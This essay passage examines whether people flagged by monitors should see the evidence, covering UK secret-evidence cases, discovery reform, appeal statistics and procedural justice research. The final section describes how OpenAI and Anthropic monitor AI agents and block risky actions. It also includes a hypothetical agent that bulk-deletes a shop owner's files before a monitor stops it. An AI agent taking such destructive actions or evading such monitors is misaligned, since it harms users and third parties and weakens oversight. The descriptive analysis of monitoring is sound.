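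*Redaction* removes names and other details from a document. The recipient can't easily tell whether too much has been removed, because she can't see what is missing. Removing too little fails to protect people, since a driver who carried only one passenger that night can identify her without her name. Hiding a name also makes the evidence harder to test, because the accused can't point out that his accuser has a grudge if he doesn't know who the accuser is. JUSTICE, a British legal campaign group, has argued from European case law that a conviction must not rest solely or decisively on anonymous witnesses. The European Court of Human Rights has since allowed exceptions when there are strong enough safeguards.

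Instead of releasing the evidence, a monitoring body could write a summary of the allegation. "You repeatedly took unnecessary detours" is almost useless to a driver, but "On 4 March you left the recommended route at Mill Road" may remind him that Mill Road was closed. However, the accuser normally writes the summary, so it will include any mistakes the accuser made in reading the evidence. If the trip belonged to another driver with the same name, the summary will also be wrong, though a date and place give the driver a chance of noticing.

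In closed review, a judge or other reviewer reads everything while the accused stays outside. Britain tries to make up for his absence with *special advocates*, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret material and argue on his behalf. Parliament introduced them in 1997 for deportation cases involving national security. A special advocate can talk freely to the accused until she has read the secret file, but afterwards she generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with him, so she usually can't ask him the questions the file raises. JUSTICE also criticises the limits on special advocates' access to evidence, their lack of accountability and judges' lack of control over who gets the job.

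### How much a terrorism suspect must know

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without charge. They could challenge their detention, but they could not see some of the evidence, so special advocates had to answer it for them. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a government could keep some evidence secret in such cases, but each suspect had to know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions.

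The court applied this test to each man separately. It found no violation for several who knew of specific allegations, such as buying particular equipment or meeting named people at particular times and places. A suspect could answer these by proving that he had been elsewhere. The court found violations for four others. One of them knew that the government had evidence of large sums passing through his bank account, but the evidence linking the money to terrorism was secret, so he could explain where the money came from but couldn't challenge the link.

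A few months later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this ruling to *control orders*, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts without a trial. All nine judges followed the European court, as UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others* explains. The government didn't have to reveal all the evidence or every detail of the allegations. But a hearing was unfair if the suspect had been given only general assertions and the case against him rested solely or decisively on secret material.

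The government's objection was serious, because secret evidence may sometimes be so strong that nothing the suspect could say would make any difference. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), Lord Phillips replied that a judge often can't be sure of this, because the suspicion may rest on a misunderstanding that only the suspect can clear up. The shortfalls shown by the Post Office's Horizon software also looked conclusive, but bugs in the software could cause them.

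The ruling still allowed the government to withhold evidence to protect its sources, but the government then had to give up the control order. It revoked AF's order rather than tell him more. Other judges then had to decide how much detail suspects must be given. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AS*, for example, the suspect's lawyer argued that his client still hadn't been told enough to give meaningful instructions.

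People whose liberty is not at stake may not get even this minimum. Kashif Tariq, a Home Office immigration officer, lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation. He claimed discrimination, and the government wanted to defend itself with secret evidence. Employment Cases Update's *Home Office v Tariq* sets out the Supreme Court's reasons for allowing this in 2011. Without a closed procedure, the Home Office might have to pay claims that had no merit, or the courts might have to refuse to hear them. The court also held that Tariq had no absolute right to know enough about the allegations to instruct his lawyers.

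Most people whom a monitor flags stand to lose a job or an account, so their position is closer to Tariq's than to AF's. Private companies don't have to meet the AF standard anyway. Meta accused Camille Hanson of fraud and deception without identifying a post. The House of Lords would have called that a general assertion, and a terrorism suspect under a control order was entitled to more detail.

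## Whether access to evidence changes outcomes, and what it costs

In the control order cases, the judges made the government disclose more because they thought a hearing was unfair without it, so they didn't need to know whether suspects who learn more also win more often. Stewart studied this question in disputes over algorithms and found that people who obtained evidence won 93% of the time, compared with 9% for people who obtained none. Much of that difference probably has causes other than the evidence.

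### What 168 cases can show

Stewart searched legal databases for cases from 2012 to 2025, which produced about 800 results, and added others from regulators, journalists and campaign groups. He kept 168 in which an algorithm had played a material part in a decision and someone had formally challenged it. Access was full if the complainant obtained the input data, the output, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. It was partial if she had only outputs or could infer a pattern from aggregate data. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Leaving out 48 unfinished cases, he got these results:

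| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The one success without access was in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

Stewart also graded the explanations people received. Among those with access, 94% won after a detailed explanation, 92% after a partial one and 94% after none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no access lost. He concludes that access matters far more than explanation. But the data can't show that explanations are useless, because nearly everyone with access won, which left almost no room for a good explanation to help, and each of the groups without access contains only four or five cases.

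The counts are also inconsistent. The main table has 11 resolved cases without access, and the table on explanations has 13. The case lists in Stewart's appendix show 1 win in 14 cases without access and 94 wins in 101 cases with it. Some of the inconsistency comes from cases against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, which he discusses as failures despite access but lists as cases without access. He did all the coding himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he made the same decision about access in 47 of them, but another researcher might have disagreed with him. These problems hardly affect the main result, since the success rate without access is between 7% and 9% on every count.

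The six lawsuits against online platforms are a more serious problem, because judges dismissed all of them before *discovery*, the stage when each side has to hand over evidence. Stewart nevertheless codes all six as having full access and says that courts examined the platforms' algorithms in detail. He uses them to argue that evidence isn't enough when the law protects the defendant. The law here is Section 230, which shields American websites from most liability for what their users post.

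In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks alleged that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. The trial judge dismissed the case based on the complaint alone. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break any law, so Google didn't have to show anyone how its recommendations worked. The Supreme Court later resolved the case under anti-terrorism law, without ruling on Section 230.

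If the six cases move to the group without access, the success rates become 98% with access (101 of 103) and 6% without (1 of 17). The correlation is stronger, but its cause is also easier to see. People often lack evidence because they have already lost. Of the 13 losing cases without access in Stewart's appendix, three were brought by Uber or Lyft drivers and ended because the drivers had agreed to private arbitration. Two more were complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which took no action. Better evidence might not have changed the outcome of any of these five cases.

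Some of the successes are also circular. Corey Pickett's case counts as a success with full access, but the success was getting access to TrueAllele's source code. Other successes came from government agencies, which can demand a company's records and tend to pursue cases they expect to win.

Stewart accepts that selection explains much of the pattern. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they can't prove, and judges may grant discovery more readily in strong cases. Still, people seldom win a formal challenge to an algorithm without getting some evidence. The study can't show how many of the losers would have won with more evidence, or how many of the winners deserved to win.

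### Opening the prosecutor's file

A change in the law is a better test, because it gives evidence to everyone charged after a certain date, however strong their case. North Carolina and Texas both adopted open-file discovery after prosecutors had withheld evidence from people who turned out to be innocent. The law professor Ben Grunwald studied the results in 2017 and concluded that the laws had not benefited defendants "in terms of charging, plea bargaining, and sentencing" (quoted in Braun, Wright and Turner, 2025, *Defense Use of Digital Discovery in Criminal Cases*).

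This is strong evidence against expecting anything like a jump from 9% to 93%. But Grunwald's measures describe the average defendant, so they could miss a benefit to a few. If open files cleared one innocent person in every 500 defendants, the average sentence would hardly change, but the reform might still be worth having.

Grunwald suspected that overworked defence lawyers weren't using the files. Prosecutors in many Texas counties now upload their evidence to a website, which records whether the defence opens it. To check Grunwald's suspicion, Braun and colleagues obtained these records for 64,413 felony cases in four counties between 2018 and 2020. Apart from a few sensitive items, the defence could get the evidence only through the website.

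Defence lawyers opened none of the evidence files in 27% of cases in the largest county and in 4%, 19% and 5% of cases in the other three, or about 15% overall. Depending on the county, 36% to 61% of lawyers had at least one such case. Actual neglect was probably worse, because a lawyer who opened one file out of ten counted as having accessed the case, and nobody can tell whether lawyers read the files they downloaded.

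Turner et al. (2024), in *Neglected Discovery*, interviewed Texas defence lawyers about why evidence disclosed to the defence sometimes goes unreviewed. The lawyers mentioned heavy caseloads, low pay, too much digital material and a lack of technical skill, and some admitted that colleagues were not diligent. A client in jail who could go home that day by pleading guilty may also tell his lawyer not to bother with the file.

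A suspended driver has more reason to open his file than a lawyer with a hundred clients, and he remembers the trips. Camille Hanson would certainly have looked at the post that Meta held against her. The Texas figures are therefore a poor guide to what people do with a short file about themselves. They do give reason to worry about schemes that rely on representatives, because a union official with 40 GPS files to compare is in much the same position as the lawyers.

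The usefulness of evidence also depends on when it arrives. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors don't have to disclose evidence discrediting their witnesses before a defendant pleads guilty. *Two Models of Pre-Plea Discovery in Criminal Cases* (Turner and Redlich, 2016) surveyed prosecutors and defence lawyers in North Carolina and neighbouring Virginia, where prosecutors could withhold police reports and witness statements. Defendants in North Carolina got most kinds of evidence more often before pleading guilty, and lawyers thought that open files reduced disputes and sped up cases. The survey found little sign that open files put witnesses in more danger, which is the usual objection to the practice.

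The survey recorded what lawyers believed, and they may be wrong about what speeds up a case. It is more convincing on the weaknesses of open files, which lawyers had seen firsthand. A right to see the file doesn't force anyone to put information in it, and relevant information was often missing even when prosecutors handed over the whole file. Open files also didn't seem to make prosecutors disclose their witnesses' criminal records more often.

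### New York's deadlines

New York's reform, which took effect in January 2020, set prosecutors a deadline for handing over evidence. According to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Discovery Reform in New York* (2025), a prosecutor must certify that she has done so within 20 days of the defendant's first court appearance if he is in custody, or 35 days if he isn't, with a possible extension of 30 days. She generally can't declare herself ready for trial without this certificate. State law gives her 90 days to be ready for the more serious misdemeanours and six months for most felonies. If she misses that deadline, the defendant can have the case dismissed, whether or not he is guilty.

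The *Discovery Fact Sheet* (2024), which presents the critics' case, reports that the share of criminal cases dismissed in New York City rose from 42% in 2019 to 62% in 2023, an increase of 20,538 dismissals a year. The critics say judges were throwing out good cases because prosecutors had missed trivial documents. Their claim that each of these cases represents a victim denied justice is too strong, since some of the defendants were presumably innocent and many minor offences have no victim.

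Gothamist's *4 charts that explain how discovery reform has affected New York’s criminal cases* reports that the reform had virtually no effect on dismissals in most of the state. In New York City, dismissals related to deadlines rose sharply, but only for some kinds of case. Rodriguez (2025), in a guide also called *Discovery Reform in New York*, identifies these as misdemeanours. Supporters of the reform could reply that the evidence had exposed weak cases, but weak cases exist everywhere, so they don't explain why dismissals rose in only part of the state.

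This pattern suggests that missed deadlines caused most of the increase. It also undermines the critics' claim that the law was unworkable, because prosecutors elsewhere in the state worked under the same law. Michael Rempel, who directs the Data Collaborative for Justice, told Gothamist that the city had "an implementation problem".

But the two explanations overlap. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that opposes the law, complains that the law forced prosecutors to triage their cases. A prosecutor who can prepare only 60 of her 100 cases in time will probably let the weakest and least serious ones lapse. The court will record 40 missed deadlines, although some of those cases would have collapsed anyway. To find out how many, someone would have to review the evidence in a sample of the dismissed cases.

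The state amended the law in 2020, 2022 and May 2025. The latest changes reduced the kinds of records that prosecutors must provide and gave judges more discretion over whether to dismiss a case, but kept the faster deadlines. The CUNY Institute for State & Local Governance's *While Gone from the Headlines, New York Still Needs to Address Discovery Reform* (2026) argues that these changes left prosecutors with the same work as before. Allowing judges to excuse late documents prevents some needless dismissals but doesn't make the documents easier to find.

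### Why successful appeals don't measure mistakes

Dismissals can't show how many defendants were innocent. Appeals have a similar weakness, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample of those a monitor has flagged. Some innocent people don't appeal because they don't know what they are accused of, and some guilty people do because they lose nothing by trying.

Suppose a company sanctions 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom did nothing wrong, and its appeal reviewers never make a mistake. The true error rate is 10%. The table shows two ways people might respond.

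| | Innocent people appeal more | Guilty people appeal more |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people who appeal | 500 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Guilty people who appeal | 450 of 9,000 | 900 of 9,000 |
| Total appeals | 950 | 950 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 53% | 5% |

The company makes the same number of mistakes and receives the same number of appeals in both cases, but the success rate is ten times as high in one as in the other. Neither rate is close to 10%. So although the Appeals Centre disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases it reviewed, that figure doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong in general.

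Comparing appeal success rates before and after a company starts sharing evidence doesn't reliably show whether access changed outcomes, because the evidence changes who appeals. A driver who sees a clear recording of himself breaking a rule may decide not to appeal, while one who sees someone else's trip in his file will appeal at once. The success rate could double without the monitor becoming any less accurate. It could also stay the same while many more innocent people got their jobs back, if more guilty people appealed as well.

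George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the disputes that reach trial are mostly the close ones, because the two sides settle when the result is obvious. If both sides saw all the evidence, they would settle more of the clear cases, and the win rate at trial might hardly change.

### Who pays for disclosure

Storage is usually the cheapest part of providing access to evidence. A terabyte of disk space costs little and can hold 500 hours of video, but a lawyer watching eight hours a day would need about three months to get through it. Someone must also remove other people's details before releasing the video. Turner and Redlich describe the extra work for prosecutors, who have to review evidence sooner, redact it, apply for protective orders and obtain records from police officers they don't supervise.

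The accused then has to read everything disclosed. Fox argues that supporters of open files overlook this burden. Some 80% to 90% of American defendants can't afford a lawyer, and their court-appointed lawyers have little time. Prison Legal News' *Buried in Plain Sight* points out that the government can now hide evidence that helps the defence by disclosing everything, since one phone can produce gigabytes of data. Handing over a whole phone's data takes a prosecutor less work than finding the four relevant minutes in its location history, and it leaves that search to the defence.

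Disputes over flags are often much smaller. Stewart estimates that companies spend $5 to $10 on each dispute over an American credit report, and €15 to €50 on each request for data under the GDPR. Suppose a ride-hailing company suspends 10,000 drivers in a year and half of them ask for their files. At €50 each, the requests would cost the company €250,000, or €25 per suspended driver, which is less than a driver can lose in a day without work.

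Stewart expects few people to ask for the evidence against them. Americans file about 8 million credit disputes a year, or about 4 for every 100 of the 200 million people who use credit, and GDPR requests are even rarer. But those rates are based on everyone whose data a company holds, and most of them have nothing to complain about. People who have just lost their income will ask far more often. Fraudsters will probably ask too, and a platform that bans millions of fake accounts would have to check that a request came from a real person before preparing a file.

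Delays in disclosing evidence affect people differently. A suspended driver earns nothing while the company redacts his file, and an innocent man in jail is held for weeks longer, though a guilty man out on bail may be happy to wait. The company could limit the harm by sending the record of the flagged trip immediately and the rest later, or by letting the driver work in the meantime if the alleged breach isn't dangerous.

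The monitoring body bears most of these costs if it shares its records. If it doesn't keep them, it avoids the costs, but the accused is more likely to lose. A company may therefore save money by deleting a log, even when the log would be useful to both sides. Rules about missing evidence can change that incentive. Under an adverse inference, the reviewer counts the missing record against the company but still weighs the other evidence, whereas a default decision ends the dispute in the complainant's favour.

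Suppose it costs a company $2 to keep the record of each decision, and one decision in 100 leads to a dispute. If missing records cost the company nothing, it will delete them all. If it automatically loses a $500 dispute whenever the record is missing, deletion costs an average of $5 per decision, so it will keep the records. If an adverse inference made it lose only half of those disputes, deletion would cost $2.50 per decision, still slightly more than keeping the record. The incentive disappears if the company can ignore the ruling, as platforms can ignore the Appeals Centre's rulings.

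A default decision can also harm someone who wasn't at fault. New York's dismissals work like default decisions, because the prosecutor loses for failing to produce evidence in time. If the police send their records late, an assault case can be dismissed, which harms the victim. The state moved closer to the flexibility of an adverse inference by giving judges more discretion over dismissals. A default decision is easier to defend for an ordinary fraud flag, where a mistake would cost the company some money.

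### An experiment that would settle it

A large platform or employer could measure the effect of evidence directly by randomly assigning everyone it flagged over some period to different groups. One group would get the usual notice. A second would also get the flagged post or trip, the data the monitor used and a short guide to reading it. A third could get all of that plus the monitor's score, to show whether the score has any further effect.

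The company must assign people to groups before they decide whether to appeal, and compare everyone in each group, including those who never appeal. Otherwise selection bias would again distort the comparison. Reviewers would hear appeals as usual, and the company would record its costs and how long each case took.

A separate panel would then re-examine a random sample from every group without knowing who had received a packet or what the first reviewers had decided. The panel needs the same information about everyone, but people who saw the evidence will have written more specific appeals. So after the first appeals were over, the company would have to give everyone the packet and invite a new statement from each person in the sample. The panel would see only those new statements and the company's records. It would still get some cases wrong, but its mistakes would be less likely to favour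 one group.

The main result would be the share of innocent people in each group who escaped the sanction, compared with the share of guilty people who did. To reliably detect a rise from 10% to 20% among the innocent, the panel would need to find about 200 innocent people in each group. That means re-examining 1,000 cases per group if one flag in five is false, which is affordable, but 20,000 if only one in 100 is false.

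Testing for evasion requires a different design, because a driver who received a packet could tell friends in the other group what had triggered his suspension. The company could instead assign whole cities, giving packets to everyone flagged in some and to nobody in others. It could then compare how much fraud the monitor missed in each group of cities. It would have to measure that fraud with random checks, since a fall in flags could mean either that drivers had stopped cheating or that they had learned to hide it.

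Most companies already withhold the evidence from everyone. A company running this study would withhold it from half the participants, and could lift the sanction on anyone the panel cleared. The participants who got only the usual notice would then have a better chance of justice than they have now, though some people would object to withholding evidence from them for research.

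## Whether access to evidence builds trust

Seeing the evidence might make people more willing to accept a decision, even if it rarely changes the result. A driver who has watched a recording of his illegal turn may still resent losing his account, but he is less likely to think the company invented the turn. This matters to companies too, because people have more reason to obey a rule they think is fairly enforced.

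### Why people who lose care about the procedure

The hope that access to evidence builds trust rests on a theory called *procedural justice*. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker developed it in the 1970s through experiments with mock trials. In one, students played a business game in which a rival accused their team of spying. Some had a lawyer who argued their side, while others had a single investigator who presented the evidence for both sides. Students thought the procedure with their own lawyer was fairer, even when they lost.

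Thibaut and Walker distinguished between *decision control*, the power to settle a dispute, and *process control*, the power to choose what the judge hears. They thought people who could present their own case would happily leave the decision to a neutral judge, because they would expect a fairer result.

The psychologist Allan Lind found that people value having a say even when it can't affect the result. In a 1990 experiment with Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students had to meet a work target. The experimenter asked some for their views before setting the target, asked others only after announcing it, and never asked the rest. Students asked beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those asked afterward still rated it fairer than those who were never asked.

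Tom Tyler, another psychologist, tested the theory outside the laboratory. He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. People's views of these authorities depended more on whether they thought they had been treated fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. In Abiri's summary of Tyler's work, people look for a chance to speak, neutrality, respect and an explanation they can understand.

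Someone judged on a log she can't see has very little process control, because she can speak but can't point to an entry that is wrong. She also can't easily tell whether the reviewer is neutral. In *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), an interview study with online moderators, one moderator recalled a user who wanted a particular colleague kept off a case because the user thought he was biased. Another said people who report through the team's bot don't know who is handling their complaint. Moderators also told users which rule they had broken but not which messages broke it, so users had to appeal to learn more.

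The theory therefore predicts that she will resist the decision even if it is correct. But Lind's experiment suggests that a polite hearing might satisfy her without access to the log. Researchers would have to vary the hearing and access to the log separately to find out which she needs.

### What Reddit users did next

Much of the field research comes from Reddit, a website where volunteers moderate each community. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, 37% didn't understand the reason for it, and 29% expressed frustration. People who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to say they would post again. This may be partly because communities that explain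 their removals are better run in other ways.

Reddit users can already see the main piece of evidence, because a removed post stays visible to its author on her profile. But they often don't get notice or reasons, since most communities don't tell people about removals. The survey is therefore useful evidence about explanations but a poor guide to what would happen if a company let people see a record it had kept hidden.

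Explanations also seem to affect behaviour. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) linked explanations to users' later posts and removals in a sample of 32 million posts, and concluded that educating users could work better than punishing them. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites research in which explanations reduced later rule-breaking. But *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user whose posts stop being removed may have accepted the rule or learned to get around it.

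In their own study of 11.8 million removal messages from 2021 to 2025, Zhou and colleagues estimated how likely each user was to have complied, kept breaking rules or sharply cut back on posting afterwards. Average compliance after a message from a bot was 4.5 percentage points higher than after one from a moderator's personal account, and 7.8 points higher than after one from a shared team account. Bot messages also led fewer users to cut back sharply on posting. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users take a bot's message less personally.

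Bots and human moderators don't handle the same cases, though. About 60% of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as being too new to post, compared with less than 20% of the human moderators' messages. A newcomer can comply with such a rule by waiting. Bots kept their advantage within each type of violation, so the mix of cases can't explain all of it, but moderators may still have taken the harder cases of each type.

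Repeat violations were more common after longer messages, especially when the post was harmful or illegal, and less common after messages that explained causes. These results depend on a minority of users, because most never had another post removed. If they hold elsewhere, a platform would do better to send a user the flagged post and one sentence about what is wrong with it than to send three pages of policy.

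### Experiments on appeals, explanations and oversight

Appeals don't reliably make people feel better about a decision. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several kinds of appeal in a large online experiment on content moderation. None improved people's sense of control or their views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, compared with having no appeal.

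Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, got a more encouraging result. They asked 267 people to judge how a bank had treated Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application it had rejected. Some participants read an explanation of the decision. In some versions, a bank employee checked the cases in which the software was unsure. Kim either had no appeal, could submit new information to the original decision-maker, or could ask a different person for a fresh decision.

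The explanation made people think that the bank had informed Kim more fairly, and the right to appeal made them think that its procedure was fairer. Both effects were substantial. Once the other factors were set aside, explanations accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of the information, and appeals for about 14% of the variation in ratings of the procedure. The employee's checks had no detectable effect on either rating. Ratings of the procedure predicted how fair people thought the whole process was better than ratings of the information did.

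But even with an appeal, participants didn't think that Kim had much of a say. They rated this from −3 to 3:

| | No appeal | Appeal with new information | Fresh decision by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim could express her views | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

The two experiments may disagree because nobody in Kim's experiment used the appeal. Participants judged a description of the right to appeal and never learned whether the bank took it seriously. Participants in the Facebook study wrote appeals, and some objected to automation itself or to the inconsistency of the whole system, which a better appeal form can't fix.

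An explanation that people understand may not persuade them that the procedure is fair, because it can show them that a company has treated them badly. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a small experiment, found that people's trust in the decision-maker correlated more strongly with how fair they thought the procedure was (0.78) than with how well they understood the explanation (0.41).

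None of these experiments gave some people the record behind a decision and withheld it from others. A more recent one, in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), came somewhat closer. It described a city's search for illegal holiday rentals to 223 people. They thought a human working with software was more competent and better-intentioned than software alone. Whether the city used public or non-public data made no clear difference to how they rated its integrity. But the experiment didn't vary whether homeowners could see their own files, which they might be allowed to do even if the public can't.

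Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed people the data behind a decision, though nobody had been accused. Participants used an algorithm to divide goods among a group, and saw a table of everyone's preferences and what each person would get. After seeing the table, some thought the division fairer and others thought it less fair. Letting the group change the division consistently raised perceived fairness.

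The claim that access to evidence builds trust is therefore mostly an inference from procedural justice theory. A company running a randomised trial of evidence access could test it with little extra work by asking everyone it flagged how fair the process was. It should ask before the appeals are decided and again afterwards, because people who win their appeals tend to think well of the process.

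### Monitoring at work

Most workplace research addresses the broader question of how people react to being monitored at all. In a 2022 meta-analysis of electronic monitoring, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance (correlation of −0.01) and a small correlation between monitoring and stress (0.11). Workers had better attitudes when their employer was open about the monitoring and when it was less invasive. But an employer can be open about what it monitors and why without showing workers their own records.

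Monitoring can even encourage the misconduct it is meant to catch. Chase Thiel and colleagues gave 200 American workers a set of tasks and told half of them they were being monitored. Those workers were more likely to cheat when they had the chance. Thiel and colleagues think that being watched made people feel less responsible for their behaviour, and they found a weaker effect among people who thought their employer treated them fairly. A short set of tasks may not fully reflect how people behave over years in a job, but the result gives employers a self-interested reason to treat workers fairly.

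### When a monitor deserves trust

Trust is *warranted* when people trust something because it is reliable and would stop trusting it if it weren't. If sub-postmasters had been able to read Fujitsu's log of known errors, they would rightly have trusted Horizon less. A drop in trust after disclosure may therefore mean that disclosure is working.

Suppose two companies run monitors, one accurate and one terrible, and ask the people they flag to rate their trust from 0 to 10. These figures are invented:

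| What people receive | Trust in the accurate monitor | Trust in the terrible monitor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare notice | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A friendly explanation and an appeal | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The evidence | 7 | 1 | 4 |

People could tell the two monitors apart only when they saw the evidence. Judged by the averages alone, the evidence achieved nothing and the friendly explanation was best. The loan experiment couldn't detect this kind of benefit, because Kim's rejection was neither right nor wrong, so there was no correct amount of trust to have in it.

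A single file is weak evidence of how accurate a monitor is overall. A driver who finds someone else's trip in his file knows that his own flag was false, but he would need the company's error rate to know whether such mistakes happen once a year or every day.

Abiri warns that disclosure can reduce trust if it exposes a badly run system and offers no way to improve it. A company might treat this as a reason to keep its records closed. That would protect its reputation, but it wouldn't help the people the company wrongly flags, and the company would be under less pressure to fix the monitor.

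The opposite danger is that a procedure earns trust it doesn't deserve. Lind's students felt better after giving opinions that couldn't change anything, and a company could exploit the same reaction by handling appeals courteously while rejecting almost all of them. Abiri uses the term "legitimacy-washing" for legal-looking procedures that don't constrain anyone. He cites research in China in which the outward forms of law made even online censorship seem more legitimate, despite the lack of independent courts or guaranteed rights. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect.

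An appeal can also succeed while the underlying fault remains, so someone who looked only at that case would think the appeal system worked. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's software suspended Native Americans because it classified surnames such as Brown Eyes and Lone Hill as fake. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the software kept suspending other people until Native American users took the story to the press.

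An expert interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that efforts to make moderation more effective are often "orthogonal" to efforts to change how people perceive it. An appeals process can make people feel heard even if its decisions separate the innocent from the guilty no better than chance.

### What people do before anyone accuses them

One-sided logs also affect people the monitor never flags. In 2025 the New York Times described Leigh Burrell, a student in Houston who got a zero because her instructor thought AI had written her assignment. She sent the university a 15-page file of screenshots and notes showing how she had written it, and got her mark back. For a later assignment, she recorded her screen and uploaded a 93-minute video of herself working.

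This is a sensible precaution, but it takes up honest students' time and makes them monitor themselves. Seeing the detector's score would hardly have spared Burrell the trouble, but a right to the evidence could help a driver much more. If he knew the company would show him its GPS trace whenever it accused him of something, he would have less reason to run his own tracking app.

People may also avoid things that the rules allow. According to Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, platforms often take down artists' accounts over nudity even when their policies permit it in art, and artists say they have learned to censor themselves to keep their accounts. An artist who doesn't know which painting got a friend banned has to guess what is safe and will probably avoid more than she needs to.

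Secret sanctions make the guessing worse. Reddit sometimes *shadowbans* users, hiding their posts without telling them. Some users wrongly suspect that they have been shadowbanned, a problem that *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) examines. They can check by posting in a little-known Reddit community, where a bot replies with whether Reddit has shadowbanned them and which of their recent posts it has removed. This form of access to evidence takes little effort to provide, and it can reassure people who were never sanctioned.

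At other times people need privacy more than access. Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School studied a Chinese mobile phone factory whose workers had found faster ways to do their jobs but went back to the official methods when managers were watching. In an experiment he published in 2012, hiding some production lines behind curtains raised their output by 10% to 15%. Access to a record of their own movements would have done little for these workers, who already knew what they had done and needed managers to accept that a faster method wasn't misconduct.

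## AI agents judged by automated monitors

A company that runs an AI agent can record every command the agent gives and every file it opens, whereas curtains could hide the factory workers from their managers. Records are therefore less likely to be missing in disputes about agents, but these disputes are harder in another way because a single flag can affect three parties.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to tidy her company's online storage, and a monitor stops it halfway because it is deleting files in bulk. The owner has to spend her afternoon working out which files are gone. A supplier who shared one of the folders may have lost documents he needed, and may not know that an agent was involved. When Uber suspends a driver, the accused person also loses the income. Here the agent is the one accused, but the owner and perhaps the supplier suffer most of the harm.

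### OpenAI's misalignment monitoring

OpenAI runs a monitor on agents that use its Astra models. It checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when the agent does something risky, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, says the system reviews the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI tells developers to treat a flag as a reason to review what the agent did, not as proof that the agent disobeyed or the user broke a rule. But the system can stop the task before anyone reviews the flag, so a false positive can interrupt the user's work immediately.

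People who use ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, get the most information. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells them to open the monitor's findings, read the full explanation and compare it with what they wanted the agent to do. If they think the agent acted properly and the option to continue is available, they can let it carry on, though the monitor may pause it again. Sometimes OpenAI can't give a detailed explanation and the user can't resume the chat, for example on a phone or when a customer has chosen zero data retention, a privacy arrangement in which OpenAI doesn't store their data.

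Businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models get less information. Their software receives an error code when the monitor stops a task. Businesses that have signed up for alerts also receive an ID number, which they can use to look up the type of error, the affected request and a reason. The reason is only a category and may be blank. OpenAI supplies no transcript, warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history, and offers no general way to resume the task. With some kinds of connection to OpenAI, the system sends alerts but doesn't stop tasks, and it doesn't cover the Chat Completions interface.

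Even a blank alert is more useful than Meta's notice to Camille Hanson, because it identifies the request that triggered it. The business can look up that request in its own records and see what the agent did, provided it kept them, as OpenAI advises. The records also matter because the monitor runs in parallel with the agent and may catch an action only after it has happened. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so someone may have to repair a half-finished job using only the business's own log.

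### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user to approve each risky action before taking it. In auto mode, a second AI model approves or blocks these actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would use this mode from August.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. The agent usually finds another route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions, or shuts down if no user is present.

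In Claude Code, users can open a list of recently denied actions, see each command and tell the agent to retry it. The list omits actions that were blocked because the monitor failed to reach a verdict. The notice of a block names the rule behind it, and users can look up the rule's full wording. Anthropic also lets them add exceptions or describe which servers belong to their company, and says that repeated blocks on the same destination usually mean the monitor lacks context. A few rules, such as the one against sending secrets to outsiders, apply regardless of what the user intended.

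Meta's users have no comparable access to the evidence. Anthropic can give more access because its monitor mainly protects users from their own agents, so they have little reason to evade it, whereas Meta's monitor protects other people from the user.

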